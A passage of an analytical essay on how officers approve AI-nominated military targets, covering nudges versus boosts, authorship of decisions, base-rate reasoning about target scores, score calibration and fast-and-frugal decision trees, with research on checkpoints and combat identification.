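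Koralus's account of autonomy offers a way to answer the worry that a boost is a subtler way of steering people because someone else decides which competence they acquire. He treats autonomy as ownership of one's judgments. Roughly, people own a judgment if they would still hold it, by their own standards, after considering an appropriate range of questions, no matter who raises them. For example, many people accept that knowledge is justified true belief until someone asks them about a broken watch that happens to show the right time. They then change their minds, and the new view is their own even though a philosopher supplied the question. Likewise, an officer can own a judgment that began with an instructor's advice to ask how old the image is.

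Koralus adds that a sophist can superficially resemble a philosopher. The questions have to help people reach a view that will hold up, and a biased selection can prevent that. Even if everything an instructor teaches is true, officers who learn only how the aid produces false alarms may become timid, and those who learn only how it misses real launchers may become bold.

Both officers and their instructors could miss some errors. Greipl describes systems that identify threats by tracking how people walk. They may flag a civilian with a disability whose movements the training data did not include. She expects such mistakes to go unnoticed when the output matches the officer's own assumptions. If the instructors share those assumptions, their course will probably pass them on.

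A skill may also go unused. An officer who got full marks on the course but approves the fortieth nomination of the night without thinking is no more the author of that approval than an untrained colleague would be. Step 3 is about what approvers are able to grasp, but authorship depends on what they base their decision on, so the argument also needs the premise that approvers use their competence. If they have no time to use it, training may mainly make it easier to blame them for the aid's mistakes. If they have time but forget, a nudge such as a prompt to open the footage could do more for authorship than another week of training.

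### Three officers and one list

A thought experiment helps separate these cases. A screen lists five trucks that may be carrying rocket launchers, and one aircraft can attack only one of them. The truck at the top is in an open field, where two sensors have confirmed a launcher within the last few minutes. The truck at the bottom is parked beside occupied houses, and the only evidence against it is one image from 40 minutes ago. The evidence for each of the other three comes from one sensor. Three officers each decide to strike the truck in the field, which is the right decision.

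Moss picks that truck because it is at the top. Reyes uses a drilled rule, which is to approve the first truck on the list that two sensors have confirmed in the last ten minutes. Tanaka compares the evidence and the likely harm for all five.

If the list is reversed and nothing else changes, Moss approves the strike beside the houses. Reyes rejects four trucks and then chooses the one in the field, as does Tanaka. In a second variation, the list is back in its original order, but a group of children gathers around the truck in the field.

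| Officer | Original list | List reversed | Original list, children at the truck in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moss | Strikes the truck in the field | Strikes the truck by the houses | Strikes the truck in the field |
| Reyes | Strikes the truck in the field | Strikes the truck in the field | Strikes the truck in the field |
| Tanaka | Strikes the truck in the field | Strikes the truck in the field | Holds fire on that truck |

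Reversing the list changes only Moss's decision, so whoever wrote the sorting rule had more influence on that decision than Moss did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, which worked as long as the wolves stood in snow. Moss relies on list position in a similar way, and makes good decisions as long as the best target is at the top.

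Reyes and Tanaka differ only when the children are present, because Reyes's rule covers sensors but not bystanders. Whether Reyes is the author of the original decision depends on what happened in training. If Reyes examined the rule, understood why two recent confirmations matter and agreed to rely on it, the decision traces back to reasons Reyes once weighed. If Reyes only memorised the rule, the reasons belong to whoever wrote it. Even if Reyes fully understood the rule, Reyes would not be the author of a judgment about the children, because Reyes never made one. The rule also protects only partly against the influence of the ranking, because if two trucks had passed the check, Reyes would have struck whichever was ranked first.

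Reversing the list can be unfair to an officer who has good grounds for trusting it. Suppose Moss knew from the aid's record that the top item had been the best target in 96 of the last 100 lists in this terrain. The ranking would then be evidence, and secretly reversing it would deceive Moss as a forged sensor report would deceive Tanaka. A fairer test is to tell Moss that someone has shuffled the list. An officer who had been relying on the aid's record would then stop and look at the trucks, while one who never had a reason for choosing the top item might well go on taking it.

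Koralus's standard seems easier for the unthinking Moss to meet. Koralus allows that a judgment could survive questioning even if the person never asked the questions. Striking the truck in the field was correct, so Moss might well stand by it after considering them. Moss would then be the author of the decision when the list is in a good order but not when it is in a bad one, which seems too generous.

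But Koralus also expects people to arrange their surroundings so that their quick choices are generally sound. His example is someone who has stocked the fridge carefully and can then eat whatever is in it. Moss didn't arrange the list or check who did.

### Whether the distinction has any moral weight

In *Nudge versus Boost*, Sims and Müller (2018) challenge the idea that nudges are easier than boosts to accuse of being illiberal. They call the contrast "a distinction without a normative difference" in their subtitle, meaning that it does not by itself make one intervention morally better than another.

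In targeting, a nudge can treat officers more honestly than training that looks like a boost, and it may leave them better placed to judge. Suppose a vendor runs a course that teaches one army's officers to read its confidence scores. The officers learn a real skill, but the vendor leaves out the kinds of terrain where the scores are least reliable. Another army nudges its officers by putting the doubtful nominations first, but it tells every officer that it does so and lets them re-sort the list with one tap.

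A supporter of boosting could reply that the vendor's course is not a real boost, because the aim of a boost has to be open. This protects the claim, but the label then adds nothing, because an army has to establish that a course is honest before it can call it a boost. Bovens similarly thinks that all such labels help with academic marketing, but that moral evaluation has to look at the details of a policy and its setting.

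The best reply is to concede that the label has no moral weight but keep the argument about authorship, which depends on whether a decision rests on reasons the approver understands. One can check this without using the words "nudge" or "boost". The label is still some evidence, because designers of boosts try to improve people's understanding, whereas a default works just as well on people who understand nothing.

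This reply succeeds, but it supports a weaker claim than supporters of boosting might like. An army has reason to find out whether approvals change when the evidence changes and stay the same when only the layout changes, but no reason to prefer a screen feature just because its designers call it a boost.

### Consent under orders

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff describe a boost as "an offer that may or may not be accepted". But officers usually attend a course because a superior has told them to, and refusing could end their career.

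How much the freedom to decline training matters depends on what it is for. Someone who turns down a savings course is living by their own priorities and will bear most of the consequences, whereas if an approver is ignorant, other people may die. Few would say that a surgeon's autonomy includes the right not to learn anatomy. Compulsory training for approvers seems justified on the same grounds, and it need not damage their authorship of the decision, just as children who are made to learn arithmetic still do their own sums.

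One of the main advantages of boosts over nudges is that people can refuse them, but this is lost when an army makes the training compulsory. The case for boosts then has to rest on the openness of the training and on the officers' freedom to argue with it. Indoctrination is also compulsory teaching, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count it among the influences that prevent people from owning their actions. Officers should be able to ask why two sensors are enough, and to get either a good answer or a better rule. If the army drills them until they no longer think to ask, they will be applying the rule by reflex.

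Consent could also come from the political system. Bovens argues that if people can authorise a spouse to nudge them, citizens can authorise an elected government to do the same. A minority may object, and he suggests that requiring the nudges to be transparent and easy to resist could protect them. By this reasoning, a parliament could authorise a protective default, under which no attack goes ahead unless the approver acts. Officers who are citizens would have had an indirect say in it.

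The people living near the truck would have had no say in the default or in the officers' training. Their safety, rather than the approver's autonomy, is the main moral reason for a protective default, and it limits how much the approver's authorship of the decision should matter.

Bovens discusses a graphic that shows what happens to 200 women with and without breast cancer screening. Screening prevents one death and leads three women to have unnecessary treatment. Britain's National Health Service declined to publish the graphic, although it gives some of the same figures in a leaflet. Bovens wonders whether officials feared that women who understood the figures better would skip screening. He suggests that it may sometimes be right to "boost a bit less to save a few more lives".

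A good answer to Bovens on screening is that a woman who declines takes the risk herself. That answer doesn't work for targeting, where an officer who understands more but decides worse puts other people at risk. If a simple default spared more civilians than trained judgment did, without stopping more valid strikes, it would be hard to justify rejecting it just to keep the approver the author of the decision.

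### Options that never reach the screen

Even Tanaka can weigh only the trucks on the list. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that AI systems can settle a decision by determining which options a commander sees. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the commander can at least see the alternatives. In the triage trap, the system has already filtered them out, and the commander can only approve what is left.

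Suppose the model puts the probability that the truck is carrying a launcher at 55 percent, and a crane at 40 percent. If the screen shows "launcher, 55 percent", a trained officer will ask about the other 45 percent. If it shows only "launcher", a trained officer may be suspicious in a general way but has no particular reason to think of a crane. Likewise, an officer is less likely to consider waiting ten minutes for the street to empty if the screen offers only a choice of weapons.

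Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell a philosophical example in which a captain orders a man called Jim to select one prisoner for execution and says that all the prisoners will die if he refuses. However carefully Jim weighs the choice, the captain, whom they call the "choice architect", is responsible for the threat. The designer of a targeting aid can have a similar effect without malice. The approver can be the author of a choice among the options on the screen even though the designer decided which options to leave out.

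A competent analyst can sometimes recover an option that an AI system has hidden. Talbert describes a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side, whose AI system monitored video from a hotel. A player from the other team left by a side exit with his head down, wearing a simple disguise. The system gave that video a low priority and ranked videos with better matches above it. When another sensor suggested that the man had gone, an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised him by his slightly uneven walk. The analyst's skill helped only because a separate clue prompted the search and the footage was still available. Talbert presents the episode only as an illustration.

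Some of his proposals are meant to improve the approver's judgment of a target that is already on the screen. For instance, he would have decision-makers state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria. He accepts that such measures cannot fully prevent the triage trap. Military doctrine would also have to specify when a system must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this slows the decision. He would relax some safeguards in missile defence, where people may have only seconds to react.

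Showing every option does not solve this either, because an approver cannot weigh hundreds of them, and any shorter list is again someone else's selection. Letting approvers inspect the selection is more realistic. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that designers must not make it unduly difficult for users to find out whether a system lets them do what they ought to do. For a targeting aid, this could mean recording the labels and targets that the filter removed and letting the approver open that record with one click.

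## Statistical literacy for reading a target score

An officer who opens the record of removed targets, or just looks at the score beside a nomination, still has to work out what the numbers mean. Suppose a system examines the phone records of 10,000 people in a town and flags those it classifies as combatants. The vendor says the system flags 90 percent of combatants and only 2 percent of other people. The system has flagged a man, and an officer wants to know how likely the man is to be a combatant. The vendor's two figures are compatible with almost any answer, not just 90 percent, because the answer also depends on how many people in the town are combatants.

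### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and base rate

The system's hit rate is the share of combatants it flags, here 90 percent. Its false-alarm rate is the share of other people it flags, here 2 percent. The base rate is the share of combatants among everyone the system examined. If 200 of the 10,000 people are combatants, the base rate also happens to be 2 percent.

What the officer needs is a fourth number, the chance that a person the system has flagged is a combatant. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, calculates it from the other three. Let C mean that a person is a combatant and F that the system has flagged them, and read P(C | F) as the probability of C given F. Then

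P(C | F) = P(C) × P(F | C) / [P(C) × P(F | C) + P(not C) × P(F | not C)].

The top of the fraction is the chance that someone is a combatant and the system flags them. The bottom adds the chance that someone is not a combatant and the system flags them anyway. For this town, the rule gives

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.02) = 0.018 / 0.0376 ≈ 0.48.

The man is slightly more likely not to be a combatant than to be one.

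Natural frequencies give the same answer by counting people. The system flags 180 of the 200 combatants and 196 of the 9,800 others, so 180 of its 376 flags, or 48 percent, are correct. The counts also make it easier to see why the figure is so low. There are 49 other people for every combatant, so 2 percent of the others is more people than 90 percent of the combatants.

If the town has only 50 combatants, most of the flags are wrong:

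| | 200 combatants | 50 combatants |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants flagged | 180 | 45 |
| Others flagged | 196 | 199 |
| All flags | 376 | 244 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 48% | 18% |

The software is the same in both columns, and so are the vendor's figures.

At 48 percent, an officer has good reason to look for more evidence. Suppose drone footage confirms 90 percent of the combatants among the 376 and wrongly confirms 10 percent of the others. That leaves 162 combatants and about 20 other people, so 89 percent of those who pass both checks are combatants. The second check helps this much only if the two sources make different mistakes. If the second source uses the same phone data as the first, it may wrongly confirm the same people, and the officer learns very little.

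### Ten percent of what?

An army could truthfully say that this system has a 10 percent error rate, since it misses 20 of the 200 combatants. Yet 52 percent of its flags are wrong. "10 percent error" means nothing until one knows what it is a percentage of, as these four readings show for the town with 200 combatants:

| What the 10 percent refers to | Flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
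| Flagged people who are not combatants | Any number | 90% |
| Combatants the system misses, if it flags 2% of the others | 180 of 376 correct | 48% |
| Other people it flags, if it also flags 90% of combatants | 180 of 1,160 correct | 16% |
| Mistakes of either kind among all 10,000 people | At best, 200 of 1,200 correct | 17% or less |

Lavender's reported error rate of roughly 10 percent of cases was probably meant in the first sense, but the wording leaves room for doubt.

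Overall accuracy is especially misleading when targets are rare. The invented system makes 216 mistakes (20 missed combatants and 196 false alarms), so it classifies 97.8 percent of the town correctly. A program that never flagged anyone would be useless, but it would be 98 percent accurate because it would be wrong only about the 200 combatants.

### Why counts are easier than percentages

*How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) reports the standard experiment on this subject. In one of its problems, 1 percent of 40-year-old women who attend breast cancer screening have the disease. The test is positive for 80 percent of women with cancer and 9.6 percent of women without it. A woman with a positive result therefore has a 7.8 percent chance of having cancer, but in an earlier study by David Eddy, 95 out of 100 physicians put the chance between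 70 and 80 percent.

In natural frequencies, 10 out of 1,000 women have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer. This calculation takes fewer steps than Bayes' rule with percentages and uses whole numbers. The counts already reflect the base rate, so someone who forgets about it will still get the right answer.

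Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 such problems to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. Each student solved every problem twice, a week apart, once with probabilities and once with frequencies. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the number was right and the written working showed a valid way of reaching it. Students met this standard in 46 to 50 percent of answers with frequencies and 16 to 28 percent with probabilities, depending on how the problem laid out the information.

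Students who got it wrong tended to make one of a few mistakes. The most common was to stop at the share of all people who have both the condition and the positive result, which for the town would be 1.8 percent. The next most common was to give the hit rate, 90 percent. Others subtracted the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, which would give 88 percent. If three officers each made a different one of these mistakes with the same data sheet, one could conclude that the man is almost certainly innocent and the other two that he is very probably a combatant.

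Professionals also benefit from frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that physicians given frequencies reached the correct answer 46 percent of the time, about as often as the students.

Later research suggests a smaller effect. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) presented a meta-analysis of twenty years of studies, published in full in 2017. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports its main result as 4 percent of people solving these problems with probabilities and 24 percent with natural frequencies, so about three quarters still get the answer wrong with natural frequencies. The gains may also go mostly to people who are already good with numbers. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) found this pattern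 in a questionnaire given to 342 college students.

The Salzburg students also had far more time for each problem than some approvers get for a decision. They spent an average of 73 minutes on the first 15 problems, or nearly five minutes each.

If the counts are reliable, the software should probably do the division for the officer and print "48 percent". But an officer who sees only the percentage cannot tell that it assumes 200 combatants, and may keep relying on it after a report that most of the fighters left town last night. An officer who has also seen the counts can work out that the flags are now much less reliable.

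### Teaching people to draw the tree

People can also learn to do the conversion themselves. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) tested a computer tutorial that took a single session of one to two hours. Some participants learned to put the numbers into Bayes' rule, while others learned to draw a grid or tree of cases. Both groups did much better immediately after training. Those who had learned the formula later lost much of their gain, but those who had learned to draw the cases did as well at the last test as they had immediately after training. The last test came five weeks later in two experiments and about three months later in another.

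Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, tested similar lessons on 43 trainees at the Canadian Forces School of Military Intelligence, who were closer to the approver's job. They solved eight problems, took a short tutorial on drawing trees of cases, and then solved eight matching problems. For most of them, the tutorial's example was about detecting insurgents.

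The test problems were set in a game show in which "mystery people" belong to Group A or Group B. In one problem, 42 percent of Group A and 2 percent of Group B have a certain attribute, and the mystery person has it. The groups are the same size, so the chance that the person is in Group A is 42 out of 44, or 95 percent, and the chance of Group B is 5 percent. Someone who confuses the chance of the attribute given the group with the chance of the group given the attribute would answer 42 and 2 percent. Mandel calls this mistake the inverse fallacy, and someone who believes that the man in the town is 90 percent likely to be a combatant is making it too.

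The answers 42 and 2 add up to only 44 percent, but they should add up to 100 because the person must be in one group or the other. Mandel used such sums to measure how well the trainees reasoned. The average sum rose from 91 percent before the tutorial to 99 percent after it. The trainees' answers also moved closer to the correct ones, and the weakest trainees improved most.

Mandel also asked the trainees to choose a group for each person. Before the tutorial, only 53 percent always chose the group they had just rated as more likely. Afterwards, 83 percent did. The first figure is more alarming for a targeting staff, because nearly half the trainees had chosen against their own estimate at least once.

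Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because there was no control group. Mandel also tested the trainees straight after the lesson, so the study cannot show how long the gains last. A bigger problem for targeting is that the two groups were the same size in every test problem. Trainees could get every answer right without dealing with a low base rate like the one that makes the town's flags so unreliable. The tutorial looks promising, but someone would need to test it again with rare targets.

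Mandel himself doubted that Bayes' rule was very useful in intelligence work at the time, because analysts seldom put numbers on their evidence and mostly used phrases like "very likely". That objection is weaker for a targeting aid that scores every nomination.

### Telling users how reliable an aid is

Soldiers face a simpler version of the problem with a combat identification aid fixed to a rifle. The soldier aims at a figure, and the aid sends a laser signal. If the figure is a friend with a working transponder on their helmet, the transponder replies. If there is no reply, the figure could be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder has failed.

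Suppose that transponders work 80 percent of the time and no civilians are present. Among 50 friends and 50 enemies, 10 friends and all 50 enemies will fail to reply, so 83 percent of those who don't reply are enemies. Among 90 friends and 10 enemies, 18 friends and all 10 enemies will fail to reply, so only 36 percent are enemies. Even 83 percent may be too low to justify shooting. A soldier who thinks killing a friend is nine times as bad as letting an enemy go should hold fire if the chance that the target is an enemy is below 90 percent.

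Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether people use such an aid better when they know how reliable it is. The study was part of a Canadian defence research project that Bryant (2009) summarises in *Combat Identification (15au)*. The researchers measured reliance with signal detection theory, which separates discrimination (how well someone tells enemies from friends) from response bias (how ready they are to shoot in general). A simple count of mistakes would mix the two.

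If researchers know the share of enemies and how harmful each kind of mistake is, they can calculate how readily an ideal user of the aid would shoot. Comparing participants with this ideal shows whether they rely on the aid too much or too little. This is a better measure than how often people agree with the aid, because agreeing with a good aid is often right.

Participants found it hard to estimate the aid's reliability themselves. Those told the true figure trusted and relied on the aid more appropriately. People who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it, but believing it was reliable was not closely related to relying on it. Telling officers an error rate may therefore do little if they distrust the people who measured it.

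The project also included two follow-up experiments. In one, how the aid was activated and the form of its signal influenced trust but generally not reliance. The other, by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, compared ways to display reliability. Participants discriminated better when the display was a graphic that faded as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when one display showed both the aid's answer and its reliability. Because the fading graphic improved discrimination, it worked more like a short-term boost than a nudge.

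The follow-ups support the original finding, but they came from the same project, so they are not independent replications. They also took place in simulations, although tests with real rifles are possible. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* reports an experiment in which 12 soldiers took part in live-fire scenarios with an identification system that was either 100 or 60 percent reliable.

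A reliability figure is also more useful in a laboratory than in battle, because the experimenters decide how many of the people encountered are enemies. A soldier who knows that transponders work 80 percent of the time, and has learned in one place to treat silence as a sign of an enemy, could make terrible mistakes where most people are friends.

### When nobody knows the base rate

Doctors can often look up how common a disease is, but nobody has counted the invented town's combatants, who are trying to avoid being counted. About 4 percent of the system's flags are correct if the town has 10 combatants, and 83 percent are correct if it has 1,000.

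An officer who doesn't know the base rate can still check a claim that 90 percent of flags are correct by working backwards. For the claim to be true, one in six of the people examined would have to be a combatant. If the officer is confident that the true share is far below that, they can reject the claim.

A vague warning is a poor substitute for an estimate. In another experiment that Bryant summarises, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village, sometimes after a briefing that described a general threat. After those briefings they reported more hostile contacts, but they were not significantly better at detecting the real ones and made marginally more false alarms. The warning seems only to have made them readier to see enemies.

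Even a good estimate goes out of date. If 150 of the 200 combatants leave the town, the share of correct flags falls from 48 to 19 percent, though the screen may look the same. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate can also change. Bryant notes that an enemy who hides among civilians can dress like them, change tactics quickly and carry unfamiliar equipment, which makes the usual cues less informative. If half of the combatants the system would have flagged stop using their phones, it will flag 90 combatants instead of 180, and only 31 percent of its flags will be correct.

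Changes in civilian behaviour can have the same effect. Frequent changes of address and phone number reportedly raised a person's score in Lavender, but families who flee their homes also move often and lose phones. If the false-alarm rate in the town doubled to 4 percent, the share of correct flags would again be 31 percent. With both changes, it would be 19 percent. An error rate measured before the war may therefore no longer apply.

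### Scores that are not probabilities

A confidence score of 85 percent can be read as the chance that the label is correct only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 85 of every 100 objects with this score match their label. A classifier can rank objects well without being calibrated. For example, it may give tanks higher scores than trucks most of the time, even if only half of the objects it scores at 85 percent are tanks.

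A score can also be calibrated in testing but misleading in use. Suppose engineers test a classifier on 100 tanks and 100 trucks, and it gives a score of 85 percent to 17 of the tanks and 3 of the trucks. The score is correct, because 17 of those 20 vehicles are tanks. An army then uses the classifier in a valley with 100 tanks and 900 trucks. If it gives that score to the same share of tanks and of trucks as it did in testing, 17 tanks and 27 trucks will receive it, and only 39 percent of those 44 vehicles will be tanks.

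Showing a count such as "17 of 20 correct" does not prevent this mistake, because the engineers chose how many tanks and trucks to test. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage exclude such samples from what they call natural sampling, in which cases turn up as often as they do in the world. An officer should therefore ask where the 20 vehicles came from and how many were tanks.

An approver can see from absolute numbers how much evidence supports a score. An aid that was right 9 times out of 10 and one that was right 900 times out of 1,000 both score 90 percent. With a fair sample, a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 55 to nearly 100 percent for the first aid and from 88 to 92 percent for the second.

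### What to show when there are no counts

For a new aid, or an old one in a new place, there may be no record of checked cases. An honest display would then show that nobody has checked the aid's labels in this area, and give the place and date of the last test. It could call the score a ranking and leave out the percent sign. If someone has measured the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, it could also let officers enter a low and a high guess for the number of combatants and see how many flags would be correct for each guess.

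Such a display should also distinguish between different reasons for doubt. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), an article in the technical digest of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, separates four problems:

- Uncertainty: the evidence about an object's identity is imprecise.
- Ambiguity: it is unclear which object the evidence belongs to, for instance because two vehicles passed close together.
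- Conflict: the sources disagree.
- Ignorance: the object may be something that is not on the software's list of possibilities.

An officer would respond differently to each of these. A sharper image may resolve uncertainty about a truck, but it will not help if the earlier evidence came from a different truck. Someone then has to go back through the footage and check where the two vehicles crossed. If the truck might be something the software has no label for, a higher score for an existing label is no reassurance.

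The transferable belief model, the mathematical method in the article's title, can also represent a lack of evidence without guessing. Suppose the software assigns 30 percent of its belief to "rocket launcher" and the other 70 percent to "launcher or crane", without favoring either. Splitting the 70 percent equally would give a launcher a score of 65 percent. An officer might read that as moderately strong evidence, although more than half of it comes from the software's inability to tell the two apart. Displaying the 30 and the 70 separately would show the officer how little is known about the vehicle.

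## Short decision rules for approving or rejecting a target

An officer who can see how little is known about a vehicle still has to approve the strike, reject it or send the nomination back. Without reliable figures, the officer can use a fast-and-frugal tree, a short sequence of yes-or-no checks, each of which can settle the decision.

### How a tree works

Paramedics in New York used a fast-and-frugal tree on 11 September 2001 to separate people who needed treatment at once from people who could wait. *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees* (Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer, 2011) opens with this example. Anyone who can walk has to wait. Someone who can't walk and is taking 30 or more breaths a minute gets immediate treatment, whatever the later checks would have shown.

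A tree with m checks has m + 1 exits, one for each check except the last, which has two. The paramedics' tree has five checks and six exits, whereas a full tree covering every combination of five answers would have 32.

No later check can outweigh an earlier one. In *FFTrees*, Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017) apply a heart-disease tree to a 65-year-old woman. Her blood-flow scan is normal and her chest pain is atypical, so the tree classes her as low-risk and stops before reaching the X-ray result that would have made her high-risk. A standard statistical model that weighs four facts together puts her chance of heart disease at 70.7 percent. Phillips and colleagues use the case to show how little arithmetic the tree needs and do not mention that the two methods disagree.

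Ignoring information usually reduces accuracy less than this case suggests. *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research* (Keller and Katsikopoulos, 2016) reviews a comparison on 30 datasets. With plenty of data, the best standard model classified 82 percent of new cases correctly and the best simple rule 78 percent. With little data, the gap narrowed to 76 versus 75 percent, because a complex model is more likely to fit the quirks of a small sample instead of real patterns.

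If the designers have records of past cases, they can rank the checks by how closely each one correlates with the truth. Otherwise they can ask experts and study the task. Targeting will often require the second method, since an army seldom learns whether the nominations it rejected were valid targets.

### A tree for one truck

Suppose the aid nominates a truck that may be carrying a rocket launcher. A simple approval tree could have four checks:

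1. Is the truck at a protected site, such as a hospital? If so, reject the nomination or refer it to a lawyer.
2. Have two sensors that share no feed both shown the launcher? If not, return the nomination for more evidence.
3. Is the strike likely to harm civilians? If so, pass it to a commander who can weigh that harm against the military advantage.
4. Is the latest image less than ten minutes old? If not, return the nomination until there is a new one. If it is, the officer may approve the strike.

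The age of the image comes last because an image can go out of date while the officer works through the other checks.

The officer can reject the strike at any of the four checks but can approve it only at the last. If the designer allowed earlier approval, say for any truck that two sensors had confirmed, the officer would never reach the question about civilians. The law requires the approver to consider that question, so the designer has little freedom over where to allow approval. The designer can still change the thresholds; for example, accepting images up to 30 minutes old would let through more valid strikes and more bad ones.

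The tree also has no check for whether a smaller weapon would do or whether the street will be empty in an hour. When a truck passes all four checks, the officer has ruled out some common mistakes but still has to decide whether to strike.

### Where to put the exits

Designers have more choice over the checks that establish what a target is. In the invented town, the system flagged 376 people: 180 combatants and 196 others. Suppose officers can check each person against drone footage, an informant's report and a partner army's watchlist. Each check marks 90 percent of the combatants and 30 percent of the others as combatants, and the three checks' errors are independent.

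If a person must pass all three, the tree approves 0.9³ = 72.9 percent of the combatants and 0.3³ = 2.7 percent of the others. If any one is enough, the tree rejects only people who fail all three, so it approves 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9 percent of the combatants and 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7 percent of the others. With the checks in this order, two more trees are possible:

| What the tree requires | Combatants approved | Others approved | Combatants missed | Wrongful approvals |
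|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 72.9% | 2.7% | 49 | 5 |
| Footage, plus informant or watchlist | 89.1% | 15.3% | 20 | 30 |
| Footage alone, or informant and watchlist together | 98.1% | 36.3% | 3 | 71 |
| Any one | 99.9% | 65.7% | 0 | 129 |

The rows use the same checks and differ only in their exits. Luan and colleagues show that moving the exits has the same effect as moving the decision criterion in signal detection theory, which is the amount of evidence someone needs before saying yes.

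The right row depends on how bad each mistake is and how common real targets are. Moving from the top row to the next one catches 29 more combatants and adds 25 wrongful approvals. An army that considers a wrongful approval more than about 1.2 times as bad as a missed combatant should therefore stay with the top row. If the town had only 50 combatants, of whom the system would have flagged 45, the same move would catch 7 more and still add 25 wrongful approvals.

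A simple vote that approves anyone who passes at least two of the three checks would beat some of these trees. It would approve 97.2 percent of the combatants and 21.6 percent of the others, which is nearly as many combatants as in the third row, with far fewer wrongful approvals. Trees do best when one check is much more informative than the rest, but here all three are equally informative.

### When the sources share a feed

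If the partner army compiled its watchlist from the same drone footage that the officers check, everyone who passes the footage check is also on the list. The strictest tree then approves 81 percent of the combatants and 9 percent of the others, which raises the number of wrongful approvals from 5 to 18.

Suppose also that the informant identified people only after an officer had shown him the footage. The three checks now amount to one, and the strictest tree approves 90 percent of the combatants and 30 percent of the others, which results in 59 wrongful approvals. The other three trees give the same result, so a commander who chose the strictest one to be safe has not prevented any wrongful approvals by doing so.

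The screen could show three green ticks in all of these cases. Luan and colleagues list correlation between checks among the factors that affect how well a tree discriminates, but an officer can't see it by counting ticks. They have to ask where each report came from. This is why the truck's tree requires two sensors that share no feed, not just two reports.

### The checkpoint study

Keller and Katsikopoulos designed a tree for soldiers in Afghanistan who had to judge whether an approaching vehicle was a suicide attack. NATO gave these soldiers a five-step scale of force, from shouting a warning to destroying the vehicle, but almost no guidance on when to move up it. The tree has three checks:

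1. Is there more than one person in the vehicle? If so, treat it as harmless.
2. Is the driver obeying signals to slow down, stop or move aside? If not, treat the vehicle as hostile.
3. Is there any further sign of a threat, such as a match with intelligence about a particular car? If so, treat it as hostile, and if not, as harmless.

The experts interviewed, who included German army instructors, agreed that the number of occupants was the strongest cue to whether a car carried a suicide attacker. Insurgents value suicide attackers and would waste them by putting several in one car.

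The researchers then applied the tree retrospectively to 1,060 incident reports from 2004 to 2009, which WikiLeaks had published. No soldier used the tree at a checkpoint. But the researchers had designed it before they obtained the reports, so they could not have tuned it to fit them.

In 1,053 of the incidents the people in the vehicle were harmless, and soldiers injured or killed 204 civilians. The other seven incidents were successful suicide attacks. The soldiers relied almost entirely on whether the driver obeyed. They stopped escalating whenever a vehicle complied, and rarely before.

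| Harmless vehicles | Number | Tree classes as hostile | Civilians injured or killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several occupants | 890 | 0 | 183 |
| One occupant, not obeying | 74 | 74 | 10 |
| One occupant, obeying | 85 | 0 | 8 |
| One occupant, obeying, further sign of threat | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Keller and Katsikopoulos conclude that the tree would have reduced civilian casualties from 204 to 78, or by more than 60 percent, but this is a rough guess. The 204 are people whom soldiers hurt, while the 78 are lone drivers whom the tree would have classed as hostile. Soldiers might not have hurt all 78, since they hurt only 13 people in those incidents. The estimate also holds only if nobody in a vehicle classed as harmless would be hurt. The researchers would still allow warning shots at such vehicles, and warning shots account for 33 of the 204 casualties. The more solid finding is that 183 of the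 204 casualties came from vehicles with several occupants, a cue that the soldiers could have used but apparently didn't.

The study can't show how many attackers the tree would have missed, because the seven attack reports each list a single attacker but give no information on the other cues. Even if the tree had caught all seven, only 7 of the 85 vehicles it classed as hostile, or 8 percent, would have carried attackers. Insurgents could also learn the rule and put two attackers in a car. Keller and Katsikopoulos reply that the army could then adapt the tree, though it might discover the need only after a successful attack.

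It is also unclear whether frightened soldiers would follow the tree. Inkstick Media's *How feelings make military checkpoints more dangerous* describes research that found little calm, rule-based judgment at checkpoints. Troops became anxious just because someone was a "military-age male." That kind of prejudice could easily affect whether soldiers see "any further sign of a threat," though it is unlikely to affect how they count occupants.

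### Teaching a tree to young officers

Banks, Gamblin and Hutchinson (2020), in *Training Fast and Frugal Heuristics in Military Decision Making*, tested whether officers can learn and use a tree. They first gave six trainers at the British Army's Infantry Battle School 32 versions of a mission in which a platoon has to secure a road junction for a convoy. For each version, the trainers rated four options: attack, defend, withdraw or call for outside firepower. The researchers started with 14 cues and found that three were enough to predict about 80 percent of the trainers' decisions: the quality of the platoon's approach, the strength of the enemy and the presence of civilians.

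The researchers then randomly assigned 58 officer cadets and junior officers, none with operational experience, to a training group or a control group. Everyone judged three scenarios at the start and three more later. In between, the training group spent about two hours learning the tree, and they judged the second set without a copy of the tree. The control group relied on their normal army training.

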